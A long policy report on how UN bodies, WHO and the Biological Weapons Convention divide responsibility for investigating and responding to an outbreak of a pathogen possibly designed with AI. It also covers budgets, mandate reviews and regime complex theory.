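WHO's powers are clearest at the start of an outbreak. The amended IHR, which WHO sent to governments in its *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), require the affected government to report within 24 hours of assessing the event as a possible international emergency. Because the 24 hours begin with the assessment, a government that is slow to assess the first cases can report late and still meet the deadline.

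If WHO hears of an outbreak from a hospital or a journalist before the government reports it, WHO must ask the government to confirm, and the government has 24 hours to reply with what it knows. If the government refuses WHO's offer of help, WHO should tell other governments when the risk is large enough. The older text of the regulations said only that WHO "may" do so. The stronger wording at first applied to 182 of the 196 states parties, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

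The WHO Director-General can declare an emergency without knowing where the virus came from, and the affected government cannot block the declaration. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General consults a committee of experts and then decides.

The handover to security officials is much less clear. When a report falls within another international organisation's competence, WHO must notify that organisation immediately. The IHR name the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would deal with a radiation leak, but the BWC has no equivalent agency. WHO could tell UNODA in confidence, but the IHR let WHO share confidential information so that governments can respond to a health risk, which is a different purpose from finding culprits.

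Doctors also collect evidence differently from police. A hospital that takes a sample to choose a treatment may not record everyone who handles it, so a court or an accused government could later reject the test result.

### From suspicion to accusation

*Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues, 2025) lists signs that might lead a country to open a criminal inquiry, including nearly identical strains in distant places, an unusually high death rate and a disease that is out of place or season. The outbreaks in the scenario's two cities would fit this list.

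According to WHO's *Deliberate events* (2024), the organization has no mandate to lead or take part in investigations of a possible attack, but it may support one run by the Secretary-General. WHO staff joined the UN team in Syria in 2013 on that basis.

Any UN member could ask the Secretary-General to investigate, including the country where the attackers bought their genetic material. The UN aims to send a team within 48 hours of the Secretary-General's decision, but that is optimistic. The UN keeps no agreed set of specialised equipment for these missions, so someone would have to obtain it, and the host government might argue over access, as Syria's did for months. At least two laboratories would then test identical samples.

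The BWC would be of limited use if the attackers acted without a state's support, because only states can violate it. A country attacked by a private group might therefore have no claim to help under Article VII, unless some government had helped the group or failed to stop it. No country had invoked Article VII by 2020, according to the Global Partnership. The attacked country would still get medical help through WHO and other agencies.

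A complaint to the Security Council under Article VI raises the same problem, because it has to accuse a state. The affected country could accuse the developer's government of breaching Article IV, which requires states to prevent weapons development. A BWC review conference invited the Council to consider such complaints "immediately" (United Nations, 2004), but the Council does not have to accept.

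The Security Council could also set up an inquiry without a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2015 it created a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia ended the team's work in 2017 by vetoing the renewal of its mandate.

The police would probably find the most evidence, because they can search homes, seize computers and compel witnesses. Each country's police can do this only at home, but INTERPOL, the international police organisation, can pass on requests and send specialists. Resolution 1540 requires all three countries to have laws against what the group did. The International Criminal Court could try the attackers only in limited circumstances, for example if the release was part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Prosecutors might refuse to give a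 UN team their evidence before a trial.

The process is most likely to fail when governments dispute the origin of the outbreak or when investigators need the developer's records.

### A disputed origin

In the scenario, signs of engineering would not prove an attack, because a vaccine laboratory could have made a similar virus and accidentally released it. WHO is best at studying outbreaks that look natural, and the Secretary-General can investigate only an alleged use of weapons. Nobody has a clear mandate to investigate a suspected accident, or an outbreak that might be either an accident or an attack.

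To get a UN team, the affected government would have to support an accusation before it knew what had happened. PRIF warns that even an allegation of biological attack could worsen international tensions. A careful government might wait for better evidence, but existing evidence would be lost as patients recovered, laboratories cleaned their equipment and companies deleted records.

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 has lasted more than five years. China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase of investigation in 2021 (Health Policy Watch, *China rejects WHO plan for next phase of COVID origins investigation*). WHO then appointed a scientific advisory group, which has no investigators of its own. The group's June 2025 report lacked critical data it had requested from China (Global Issues, *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity*, 2025). WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus,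 said that all hypotheses, including a laboratory leak, "must remain on the table" (Global News, *WHO still seeking COVID-19 origin*, 2025).

Some suspicions of deliberate release are easier to settle. Rumours surrounded an Ebola outbreak in Uganda in 2022 and a 2023 outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in a Polish city that served as a hub for aid to Ukraine. Brackmann and colleagues note that local health agencies found natural origins for both. Those governments wanted an answer and had the expertise to find one. An international team would be most useful where a government lacks the expertise or does not want an answer, but a government that does not want an answer can keep the team out.

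### The developer's records

Once the police had the laptop, they would want the AI company's logs, which might show what the group had asked, whether the model had refused, and whether another account was asking similar questions. Doctors would also have reason to want the logs, because a record of the design could help vaccine makers and a warning of a second attack could save lives.

Only the authorities in the AI developer's country could force the company to hand over its logs. Police elsewhere would have to request the logs through those authorities, which often takes months, and the company might delete them in the meantime under its normal privacy rules. A UN convention on cybercrime, adopted in December 2024, sets out how governments should help each other preserve and share electronic evidence of serious crimes. It needs forty ratifications to take effect, and it gives the power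 to obtain evidence to national authorities, not to the UN.

The company might not know which country to warn. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that in the five cases Anthropic disclosed, the users had hidden their countries.

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a government must tell WHO about a health risk outside its territory when infected people, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods cross a border. A chat log does not meet this condition, so if an AI developer told its government that a foreign outbreak was engineered, the government would have no clear duty under this rule to tell WHO, although it would have a strong moral reason to.

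The company could contact WHO directly, because WHO may consider reports from any source. But WHO would have to check the report with the affected government, and could keep the company's name confidential only with good reason. A company worried about lawsuits might prefer to speak to its own government.

During a crisis, the Security Council is the only UN body that could order an AI developer's government to secure the developer's logs and share them with investigators. If the developer were American or Chinese, its government could veto the order. The order also would not help if the people who designed the pathogen had run an open model on their own computer, because the developer would have no logs of what they did.

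### The UN BioRisk Working Group

The UN is trying to improve these handovers through the BioRisk Working Group, which UNODA and WHO have led jointly since 2020. The group has 30 member organisations, according to WHO. It coordinates its members but does not give them new powers.

The first phase of the UN BioRisk Working Group ran until November 2022. According to UNODA's *About the UN BioRisk Working Group*, members surveyed how ready UN organisations were for biological risks and wrote guidance on responding to a deliberate attack. They also surveyed civil society organisations and tested the guidance in an exercise for directors. In the second phase, the group is trying to fit a framework for deliberate biological events into the UN's general crisis policy.

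That framework is older than the group. The BWC's support unit began the project behind it in 2017, with Canadian funding, and modelled it on a joint plan that international organisations use for radiation emergencies. It describes what each organisation would do after an attack on people, animals or crops. It is informal and non-binding, and doesn't change any organisation's mandate. In its 2020 account, the Global Partnership said that no organisation would lead the overall response to a major deliberate outbreak.

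WHO, INTERPOL, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN's humanitarian and counter-terrorism offices helped draft the framework. None of the UN's main AI bodies did, and the newest did not exist yet. If officials following the framework found signs on the seized laptop that a chatbot had been used, they would have to work out for themselves whom to ask about it.

In November 2019, 45 people from 19 UN offices and several other organisations took part in a remote exercise on the framework to test whether the organisations could reach each other in an emergency. The test was modest but sensible, since officials must be able to contact each other before they can discuss whose mandate applies.

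Little is public about the results of the Working Group's activities. UNODA says the survey provided "valuable insights" and the directors' exercise identified potential gaps, but it does not name the gaps. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of weaknesses could help an attacker. But the evaluators of a 2022 exercise on the Secretary-General's Mechanism published a report on what went wrong, and the Working Group could publish a similar summary. Without one, governments outside the group cannot tell whether the procedures would work.

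### What the exercises found

The 2022 exercise in Berlin is the best public test of a UN investigation. Nineteen experts from 16 countries spent ten days investigating a fictional outbreak of drug-resistant plague among refugees, which the affected country blamed on its neighbour. They had to cross difficult borders, negotiate with officials, interview patients and deal with the press. Brackmann and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is ready for use, but all of them had helped to organise or evaluate the exercise. The evaluation led to new courses on sampling and interviewing.

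The Berlin exercise did not test what happens when a government refuses an investigation, because the affected country had asked for one. The Trench's *Emergency assistance* describes an exercise on an earlier stage, in which 26 diplomats and experts considered when a country could ask for help under Article VII. Their scenario also involved plague in several places, this time from a genetically modified strain.

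Exercises for senior leaders have focused more on politics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has run a series of them with the Munich Security Conference. In the 2019 exercise, experts disagreed over whether the UN needed a permanent coordinator for such outbreaks and how much effort to put into finding the perpetrators (NTI). In the 2021 scenario, players learned only late in a pandemic that terrorists had started it with an engineered virus.

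The 2025 exercise is the closest to this case. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes how 14 leaders and experts worked through a fictional virus attack by an extremist group that had posed as a biotechnology company and used biological design tools. The organisers chose the death toll of 60 million, so it isn't a forecast.

In the scenario, the authorities identified the attackers within a month of the first move and confirmed the use of AI from evidence at the group's compound, so players never had to get records from a developer in another country. An international commission of inquiry formed only a year later, to recommend how to prevent another attack.

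The participants agreed that existing institutions, including WHO and the BWC, lacked the expertise and speed to deal with AI-enabled threats. They still preferred improving these institutions to creating entirely new ones, though they also wanted an official international forum where governments could discuss the risks and agree on warning signs. Such a forum might help before an attack, but it would not give anyone the authority to investigate afterwards.

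*Infinite Potential*, an April 2026 RAND report by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident, and governments and private groups then raced to acquire similar weapons. The participants ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. They were advising the United States, so the report is less useful for deciding how the UN should respond. Earlier detection would help in almost any scenario, but it would not establish who was responsible.

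### A joint mechanism for outbreaks of unknown origin

*The Joint Assessment Mechanism*, a white paper from NTI, proposes a way to investigate an outbreak before anyone makes an accusation. A small permanent team in the Secretary-General's office, with a WHO liaison officer and a list of experts who could travel at short notice, would "establish the facts regarding the origins of an unusual outbreak". NTI wants it to start work within 48 hours of UN authorisation.

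In the scenario, WHO could ask for an assessment as soon as the laboratory found signs of engineering. The assessment team would combine health data with public information such as scientific papers, satellite images and financial transactions. If the outbreak looked natural, WHO would take the lead again. If it looked deliberate, a government could request an investigation under the Secretary-General's Mechanism. If it looked accidental, the Secretary-General would decide what to do next.

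This would avoid the awkward need to accuse someone first. It would also let WHO keep some distance from a security inquiry that might make governments less willing to share health data. However, a WHO officer would sit on the team and WHO would supply much of its information, so a suspicious government might see little separation between WHO and the inquiry.

The biggest objection to the proposal is that a country suspected of causing an outbreak could refuse to cooperate. Kane and Yassif (2022) support the proposal in *A Better Way to Detect the Origins of a Pandemic* but call this a core challenge. NTI's only answer is strong incentives and norms, which governments have yet to create. Public data such as satellite images could narrow the possibilities but could not replace a laboratory's records. The team would also have no power over an AI company.

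NTI acknowledges two other limits in its footnotes. Sending people into the field safely would probably take weeks, and WHO would often be there already. If the team found that an attack was likely but no government would allege one, the case would end as it would today, though the team's findings might still embarrass governments into acting.

Some states would also object that the mechanism duplicates existing bodies. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs raised a similar objection when experts updated the Secretary-General's Mechanism in the 2000s. It wanted that mechanism to cover only alleged use by states, to be as unintrusive as possible and not to duplicate other verification work. A team with a mandate to examine accidents and private groups would go well beyond those limits.

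The Secretary-General could create the mechanism without a vote or ask the General Assembly to do it. NTI thinks the first route is more feasible, although it would still need broad support from governments. The Assembly's recent record supports this view, since in September 2026 its members could not agree even on a general declaration about preparing for pandemics (Peltz, 2026, *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness, but hits a speed bump*). But the Assembly controls the UN's budget, so a team created over the objections of many members might have few staff. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so the choice will fall to the next Secretary-General.

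## What do staffing, budgets and mandate registers show?

The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has four agreed posts, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate for the equivalent treaty on chemical weapons, has about 500 staff. Most of the difference comes from the tasks governments gave each body. But BWC members have also repeatedly failed to pay, or even discuss, their treaty's small costs. On AI, the General Assembly asked its new scientific panel for a yearly report but gave it no new money.

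### Staff and money

The figures below are rounded, and the years differ because the organisations budget on different cycles.

| Body | Staff | Money | Arrears, cuts and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC support unit | 4 agreed posts (2025) | Just over $2.1 million a year for the whole convention (2024) | Repeated arrears |
| OPCW | About 500 (mid-2020s) | Roughly €80 million a year (mid-2020s) | Members approved a two-year budget in November 2025 |
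| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | About 2,500 (mid-2020s) | Over €400 million a year in its regular budget (mid-2020s) | Late payments by some members |
| Resolution 1540 experts | 6 (March 2026), down from 9 (2016) | UN regular budget | Cuts across the UN in 2026 |
| WHO, all work | About 9,400 (January 2025) | $4.2 billion for 2026–27 | Plans to lose roughly a quarter of posts by mid-2026 |
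| AI Panel's secretariat | No new posts in its founding resolution (2025) | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | Cuts across the UN in 2026 |

The OPCW needs inspectors and laboratories because its treaty lets it visit sites. The BWC gives its unit's staff no right to enter a laboratory, so they could not do so even with the OPCW's entire budget. The gap between the two bodies therefore does not show that the BWC's unit should be a hundred times larger. The IAEA's total is misleading because the agency also works on reactor safety, medicine and farming, and inspections take up less than half of its regular budget. WHO's total is almost no guide to its biosecurity work, which occupies a small number of specialists in an organisation that mostly does other things.

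It is fairer to compare the resources of the BWC Implementation Support Unit with its own job. According to its background paper for a UN conference, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), the staff run meetings, help countries join the treaty and carry it out, keep a database of offers and requests for assistance, and collect members' yearly declarations. The record for one year was 113 declarations, from about 60 per cent of members, and by 12 September 2025 the unit had already received 108 for the next. The unit has no mandate to check the declarations, and its four staff, who also have meetings to organise, would struggle to read them closely.

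The unit can be a little bigger than its agreed size. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five of its officers and an intern. Donors may pay for some of these posts, which would explain the difference, and they certainly pay for much of the work around the unit. The European Union funded a regional workshop in Qatar and a fellowship for young scientists, and the Global Partnership is funding a four-year project in Africa. In August 2026, according to CBW Events, five governments and the EU paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the treaty talks. This help is useful, but donors can choose what to support and when to stop.

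### Small bills, often unpaid

The BWC receives nothing from the UN's regular budget, which is funded by members' yearly dues and pays for most of the Secretariat's core work. The treaty's members share the cost of their meetings using the UN's scale of dues, adjusted for the treaty's different membership, as UNODA's *Financial Matters* explains. In September 2024, UNODA put the convention's annual budget at just over $2.1 million. Before the adjustment, the United States would owe about $460,000 at its UN rate of 22 per cent, and a country at the minimum rate of 0.001 per cent would owe about $21.

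Even so, late payment has threatened the unit's existence. The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017) describes how Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which keep the treaty's official documents, wrote to other members that March, when the available money would cover staff contracts only until the end of April. In 2018 the formal annual meeting was a day shorter because of arrears. Delegates met informally on the lost day without interpreters, which put some of them at a disadvantage, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, the network that publishes Guthrie's reports.

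*BWC Meeting Stumbles Over Money, Politics* (Mackby, 2019) reports that members at that 2018 meeting agreed to create a Working Capital Fund as a remedy. This reserve later held about $630,000 and made planning easier. One contribution came from outside government, and members disagreed over whether to allow such gifts, an early version of the current dispute over EU money. The fund did not settle what should happen to members that fail to pay, and delegates were still discussing the wording on arrears in August 2025 (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2025).

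More recently the obstacle has been procedure. In December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for a three-day annual meeting, where Russia raised the same objections the meeting had faced in the previous two years. The chair suspended the session for consultations that were meant to take 20 minutes but lasted 90, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The meeting closed that day without adopting its programme of work or its rules of procedure.

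Delegates set the dates for 2026, but the chair could only draw their attention to the reports on the treaty's finances and the support unit's work. Guthrie wrote that members had not properly discussed either subject since the 2022 review conference. Three weeks earlier, the chemical weapons treaty's members had adopted a two-year programme and budget (OPCW, 2025). The BWC's next annual meeting opens on 14 December 2026 and could face the same objections, while members need to decide whether they can afford two new mechanisms.

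### Cuts in the rest of the UN

The BWC has its own budget, which partly shelters it from the UN's wider financial crisis. The Secretary-General proposed cutting the UN's regular budget for 2026 by about 15 per cent and its posts by nearly a fifth. The United Nations budget document also proposed cutting a separate account that supports peacekeeping by 11.2 per cent and its posts by 13.5 per cent. The Assembly reversed some of the proposed cuts to the regular budget and approved about $3.45 billion. The UN had less cash than that figure implies because members owed it about $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, a record amount.

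The Resolution 1540 experts and UNODA are more exposed, since both depend on the regular budget. In its 2026 budget plan, UNODA committed to improving how the UN anticipates, prevents and responds to emerging biosecurity risks. If it loses a few specialists, the BWC's unit, the Secretary-General's Mechanism and the BioRisk Working Group could all suffer at once, although their mandates are formally separate.

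The AI Panel depends on staff that other offices can spare. Its founding resolution includes the phrase "within existing resources", which helps win votes because it means governments would not have to pay more. When those resources shrink, the Panel's support can shrink too, even if no one votes to weaken it. Voluntary contributions can fill the gap, but donors may have their own priorities. According to Global Issues, 80 per cent of the UN's funding in 2023 was voluntary, and donors had earmarked 85 per cent of that, or about two thirds of all UN funding, for particular purposes.

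### What UN organisations ranked as AI risks

The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) tried to take stock of the UN's own work on AI. The board brings together the heads of UN organisations, and its Inter-Agency Working Group on AI prepared the paper. The group sent a survey to 57 UN entities, received 45 replies and interviewed ten of the respondents at more length.

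Most respondents put data bias, discrimination and the widening digital divide among the top three AI risks for the UN to address. Misinformation, hasty deployment without safeguards, and cybersecurity followed. Nearly all wanted the UN to prioritize helping public administrations build capacity. In a separate annex, the group described ten major risks or challenges of AI, none of which was biological misuse. The closest was a warning that people could use open-source AI maliciously, and the group's example was misinformation spread by automated accounts.

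The survey is poor evidence of how dangerous AI-assisted biology is. It asked what the UN should prioritise, so an office could have thought the danger serious but left it to national governments. Each entity counted equally, so the answers from WHO and UNODA had no more weight than those from the postal union and the tourism agency. The research also began in October 2023, well before the main trials of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory.

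The survey is better evidence of how UN organisations saw their own work on AI. Most of the respondents deal with development, rights, or a single industry or service, so bias and unequal access were the AI problems they were likely to meet. A later survey might produce a different ranking, but the mix of organisations would still raise the rank of those two problems.

The group also listed UN instruments that might bear on AI, marking each as "on AI", "interrelated with AI" or "applicable to AI", and noting which bind governments. It marked the BWC as binding and "applicable to AI", but marked no binding instrument as "on AI". The binding instruments are older treaties on subjects such as human rights, labour, aviation and copyright, while the instruments on AI itself are standards, guidance and reports.

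The BWC's entry shows that in 2024 UN officials thought the treaty could apply to AI in some way, and that the heads of other UN organisations accepted a paper saying so. A diplomat who wants to raise AI at a BWC meeting can cite the entry, but it does not specify which article applies or whether that article covers a model or dataset.

The annex also has limits as a legal source. The group marked the Sendai Framework on disaster risk as binding, although governments adopted it as a voluntary agreement. It included three WHO documents on AI in health care but not the International Health Regulations. The group called its list "indicative and non-exhaustive", so that omission is not a legal judgement.

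The paper also described one modest link between AI and disarmament. With EU support, UNODA was teaching young AI practitioners how misuse of civilian AI could threaten peace and security, which the group called "upstream arms control". On the most extreme dangers, the group said only that the UN needed to discuss further whether it could play a role.

### What happened to the inter-agency AI group

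Public accounts of what became of that working group appear to conflict. The dates in the title of the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's page, *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, imply that the group has ended. On its own page, *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, ITU describes the group in the present tense and says it has more than 50 member entities. The General Assembly had meanwhile named the group as a source of support for the AI Panel.

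The minutes of the meeting that decided its future, in the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025), explain the difference. The High-level Committee on Programmes coordinates policy among UN organisations. The events ran as follows:

- October 2020: the committee created the group as a temporary body, led by ITU and UNESCO.
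- October 2024: the committee supported another 12 months of work and asked for a few practical results.
- Spring 2025: the committee's chair said that the group's mandate would end at the October session.
- 26 August 2025: the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to use UN-wide capacities, including the group's, to support the Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- 2 and 3 October 2025: the committee ended the group's mandate, and its members strongly supported turning the group into a separate body.

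Both pages are right, because the group lost its parent committee but kept its members. ITU now calls it a "stable institutional coordination mechanism", with ITU and UNESCO as its secretariat. The committee's chair had already announced the group's end when the Assembly named it. This probably did little harm, because the Assembly's request was to draw on what UN organisations know about AI, whichever committee the group reported to.

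AI coordination could become permanent only by leaving the committee, whose working groups are temporary by design. The disadvantage of leaving is that the committee had set deadlines and asked for specific results. In October 2025 ITU and UNESCO still had to consult the members on new terms of reference. A body that in effect writes its own instructions may more easily avoid difficult subjects.

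The group's main recent product is an online hub listing more than 700 AI initiatives by over 50 UN entities. The hub should make it easier to see what each entity is doing, but the group can't order an agency to start or stop a project. When committee members described how AI was becoming relevant to their work, they mentioned climate data, humanitarian aid, intellectual property, space and the environment. UNODA attended that session, but WHO is not on the list of participants. One attendance list is weak evidence, but anyone hoping to put engineered pathogens on the group's agenda would need both there.

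### Counting mandates

The UN's attempt to count its mandates is part of UN80, the reform programme that Secretary-General António Guterres launched in March 2025. According to the review he published that July, mandates generate more than 27,000 meetings a year and about 2,300 pages of documents a day, which together cost an estimated $360 million a year. The BWC's annual budget would cover about two days of that spending. The average word count of General Assembly resolutions had also grown by 55 per cent since 2020.

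The UN counts 40,000 resolutions, which Global Issues calls "active mandates". Many of them must have been carried out long ago, such as those that created peacekeeping missions that have since ended. The UN's new online register gives a smaller figure that is probably closer to what offices work under today. It showed 3,959 source documents and 5,902 citations, with 109 UN entities, according to the United Nations' *Resources & Documents*.

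This comes to about one and a half citations per document. This average does not measure how much work overlaps, because two offices can cite the same resolution for quite different tasks. It is also disputed whether shared mandates cause duplication.

Counting the register's entries on AI and biology would not show much either, because one resolution may assign a dozen tasks on AI while another only mentions it in passing. A larger problem is that Guterres's review covered mandates from the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, while most of the rules on pathogens come from the BWC and its conferences or from WHO's assembly. Even on AI, ITU cites a 2024 resolution from its own standards assembly and a 2025 resolution from its development conference.

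Guterres wants more mandates to include a review date so that outdated work can be ended. Few have one now. Review dates make sense for the Assembly, which can renew or end a task by vote, but they are riskier where decisions require consensus. The BWC's support unit needs a new mandate from each review conference, and received one in 2011, 2016 and 2022. The next decision is due in 2027, when any single member could block renewal and close an office that nearly everyone wants to keep.

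The Assembly took up some of Guterres's proposals on 31 March 2026. As IISD (2026) reports, its resolution turned an informal working group into a formal one, open to all member states and observers, with a series of deadlines:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| End of May 2026 | Templates for resolutions, and model clauses for reviewing and ending mandates |
| End of August 2026 | Criteria for renewing, merging or retiring the Assembly's mandates, and a method for reviewing existing ones |
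| Mid-December 2026 | Options for reviewing related mandates together |
| End of March 2027 | Consideration of the Secretary-General's review of inactive, duplicative or completed mandates |
| 30 April 2027 | End of the group's work |

The Assembly has separate resolutions on civilian AI, military AI and the BWC. Reviewing them together could show whether any of them covers a civilian AI model that helps someone make a weapon. But the working group's criteria apply only to the Assembly's own mandates, so they cannot be used to merge Resolution 1540 with another mandate, rewrite the BWC or give WHO a new task.

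The AI Panel falls within the working group's remit. The group finishes about five months before the start of the Assembly session that will review the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Governments that want to close or shrink the Panel could then argue that it duplicates other scientific reports on AI. The Panel's supporters could point out that few of those reports come from a body whose members the whole UN appointed. They could also ask for the posts and money that the Assembly left out in 2025.

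## Why do mandates divide responsibility for overlapping risks?

The original division of responsibility arose mostly because governments created the UN's health, disarmament and technology bodies at different times and for different problems. That history does not explain why the General Assembly limited its new AI bodies to civilian matters in 2025, two years after the Security Council heard warnings about AI and biological weapons. The division has lasted mainly because powerful governments want different things from any broader mandate, and each prefers the present arrangement to its rivals' version.

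### Overlaps, gaps and handover failures

Divided responsibility can mean an overlap, where two or more bodies have authority to act on the same matter, or a gap, where none does. It can also mean a handover failure, where one body has authority to act but lacks information that someone else holds.

| Case | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing research on whether civilian AI models help people make pathogens | Overlap | The AI Panel and WHO's advisers on dual-use research may both do this, and so could the proposed BWC science body |
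| Collecting samples after an alleged attack | Overlap | WHO and a team sent by the Secretary-General may both work at the site |
| Ordering a company to test or withdraw a model | Gap | Only national authorities can do this |
| Inspecting a laboratory suspected of designing a weapon with AI | Gap | The BWC bans the weapon but has no inspectors |
| Investigating an engineered virus that may have escaped by accident | Gap | The Secretary-General's Mechanism covers only alleged attacks, and WHO cannot enter a country without consent |
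| Connecting an outbreak with a chatbot user | Handover failure | Investigators may pursue the case, but the company has the logs |
| Passing on health data that points to an attack | Handover failure | WHO may share confidential data to protect health, not to find culprits |

The Security Council could close any of these gaps with a binding decision, so "gap" here means that no body has standing authority. Both handover failures are predictions, because no known outbreak has come from a pathogen designed with AI. The closest real example is the search for the origin of COVID-19, in which WHO's advisers lacked data they had requested from China.

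When a handover fails, the cause is often a gap in the rules. When Anthropic blocked five scientists in 2026, there was no international rule on whom it should inform. Better contact lists would help a company that wants to give a warning, but they would not make a reluctant company give one.

Overlaps are the least worrying of these problems. If the AI Panel and a BWC science body both reviewed the laboratory trials, one group might catch the other's mistakes, and the second review would take only a modest amount of experts' time.

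### The theory of regime complexes

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex. By "regime" they mean a set of rules and procedures that governments have agreed on for one subject. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) defines a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area" and calls each institution in the array an elemental regime.

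Treaties are nonhierarchical, meaning that nobody can reliably decide which of two prevails when they conflict, as a court or parliament usually can with national laws. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, note that the UN Charter claims precedence over other treaties, but that governments and courts can and often do contest such claims.

Raustiala and Victor studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes. In 1983 members of the FAO, where developing countries had the most influence, declared these resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States wanted stronger patents, so it pursued them in the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization, where it could offer access to its market in return. Environment ministries wrote other rules into the Convention on Biological Diversity, which let countries of origin claim a share of the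 benefits. Negotiators at WHO are now having much the same argument about viruses.

From this history Raustiala and Victor drew four expectations, which can be applied to AI and pathogens:

- **Path dependence:** existing institutions limit what governments can easily create next. Agencies would take up AI within their old remits, as ITU has done.
- **Forum shopping:** governments take an issue to the institution most likely to give them what they want.
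- **Legal inconsistency:** rules conflict where two institutions meet, and negotiators often hide the conflict with vague wording. The pathogen-sharing annex, which must provide both traceability and open access to data, is a likely case.
- **Rules settled in practice:** governments try out interpretations first and change the formal rules later. National decisions about which AI models to restrict may therefore shape what Article IV of the BWC requires before any conference discusses it.

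Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, applied the idea to climate change, where governments had tried for two decades to build one comprehensive system. They thought a looser set of institutions was likely to persist and could work better than any single system governments would accept. In a draft of the article (Keohane and Victor, 2010), they expected a comprehensive regime only where nearly all the most powerful actors want much the same thing. By that test, one authority over AI and pathogens is unlikely any time soon.

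Other scholars, including Geith (2026) in *The AI governance regime complex*, have since applied the theory to AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the theory suits commercial AI, where regulators and standards bodies work on a common problem, but not the security programmes of rival states, which have incompatible goals. This objection is reasonable for military AI but less convincing for biology, where the United States and Russia have both belonged to the BWC since 1975 and for decades let WHO inspect their smallpox stocks.

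### Bodies founded for different problems

History explains the older bodies' mandates well. ITU began with the telegraph, and the diplomats who wrote the BWC were thinking of state programmes that grew microbes in large quantities. Neither ITU's founders nor those diplomats could have assigned responsibility for software that designs viruses.

Alter and Raustiala point out that creating an institution can also be easier than changing one, because reform means confronting entrenched interests. Governments set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, for example, although WHO already worked on all three diseases. On this account, the present division built up without an overall design as governments added a new body for each new problem.

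This explanation fits the recent bodies less well, because governments had chances to widen mandates and did not take them. They left biological risk off the Global Dialogue's list of topics despite the warnings at the Security Council. WHO's members finished amending the International Health Regulations in 2024 without adding anything on AI.

### Keeping civilian and military matters apart

Governments have deliberately separated civilian and military AI. They limited the Assembly's AI resolution to non-military AI and exempted national defence from the Council of Europe's AI convention. They also discussed the two on different days in September 2025. The Security Council debated AI and security on the 24th, and Klare reports that delegates did not discuss military uses at the Assembly's launch of the Global Dialogue on the 25th.

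There are good reasons for some of this division. A government may report an outbreak more readily to a health agency that has no part in weapons inspections, a concern that shaped the 2005 health regulations. Other reasons are more self-interested. For example, an army that uses AI does not want forty foreign scientists assessing its use of the technology.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has a broad mandate, but Western governments saw little military value in biological weapons when they agreed to it. Armed forces expect AI to be very useful, which probably explains why their governments will not accept an equally broad mandate for it.

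### What consensus does to a mandate

A consensus rule favours narrow mandates because each state can remove whatever it dislikes. States can also block the rules for making decisions. Keohane and Victor recount in their draft that governments in the UN climate talks went for years without formal voting procedures because adopting them required unanimous consent, which oil exporters refused to give. The long failure of BWC member states to agree on inspections fits the same pattern.

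The consensus rule explains less about AI. The General Assembly could have voted on the AI Panel's mandate, and the lopsided vote on the Panel's members suggests that a broader mandate could have passed without everyone's agreement. Its supporters probably sought consensus because a panel on AI is of limited use without the countries that develop AI. Requiring consensus obstructs action most where governments already disagree, so it holds back the Biological Weapons Convention far more than the Australia Group.

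Raustiala and Victor also found that broad negotiations with a public deadline usually ended in a vague agreement. Specialised forums moved quickly when the main parties agreed, but otherwise could sit idle for years. The record on AI and biological risks fits this pattern. Governments accepted the AI Panel and the Dialogue in outline at a summit in September 2024 and left the details for later. The BWC's members, in a much more specialised forum, have missed several chances to agree on a science body.

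### Choosing a forum

These negotiations include several examples of forum shopping. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons went to the General Assembly to avoid a consensus rule, and some BWC delegates have discussed moving science advice to the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Developing countries seek access to biological technology through the BWC, WHO and the biodiversity treaties at the same time.

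American officials have been the most open about which forums they reject. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). At the Security Council the next day, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that dialogue must not move towards global governance and that countries should make their own rules, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* (2026). The administration prefers partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), which reports on a meeting in Washington that June.

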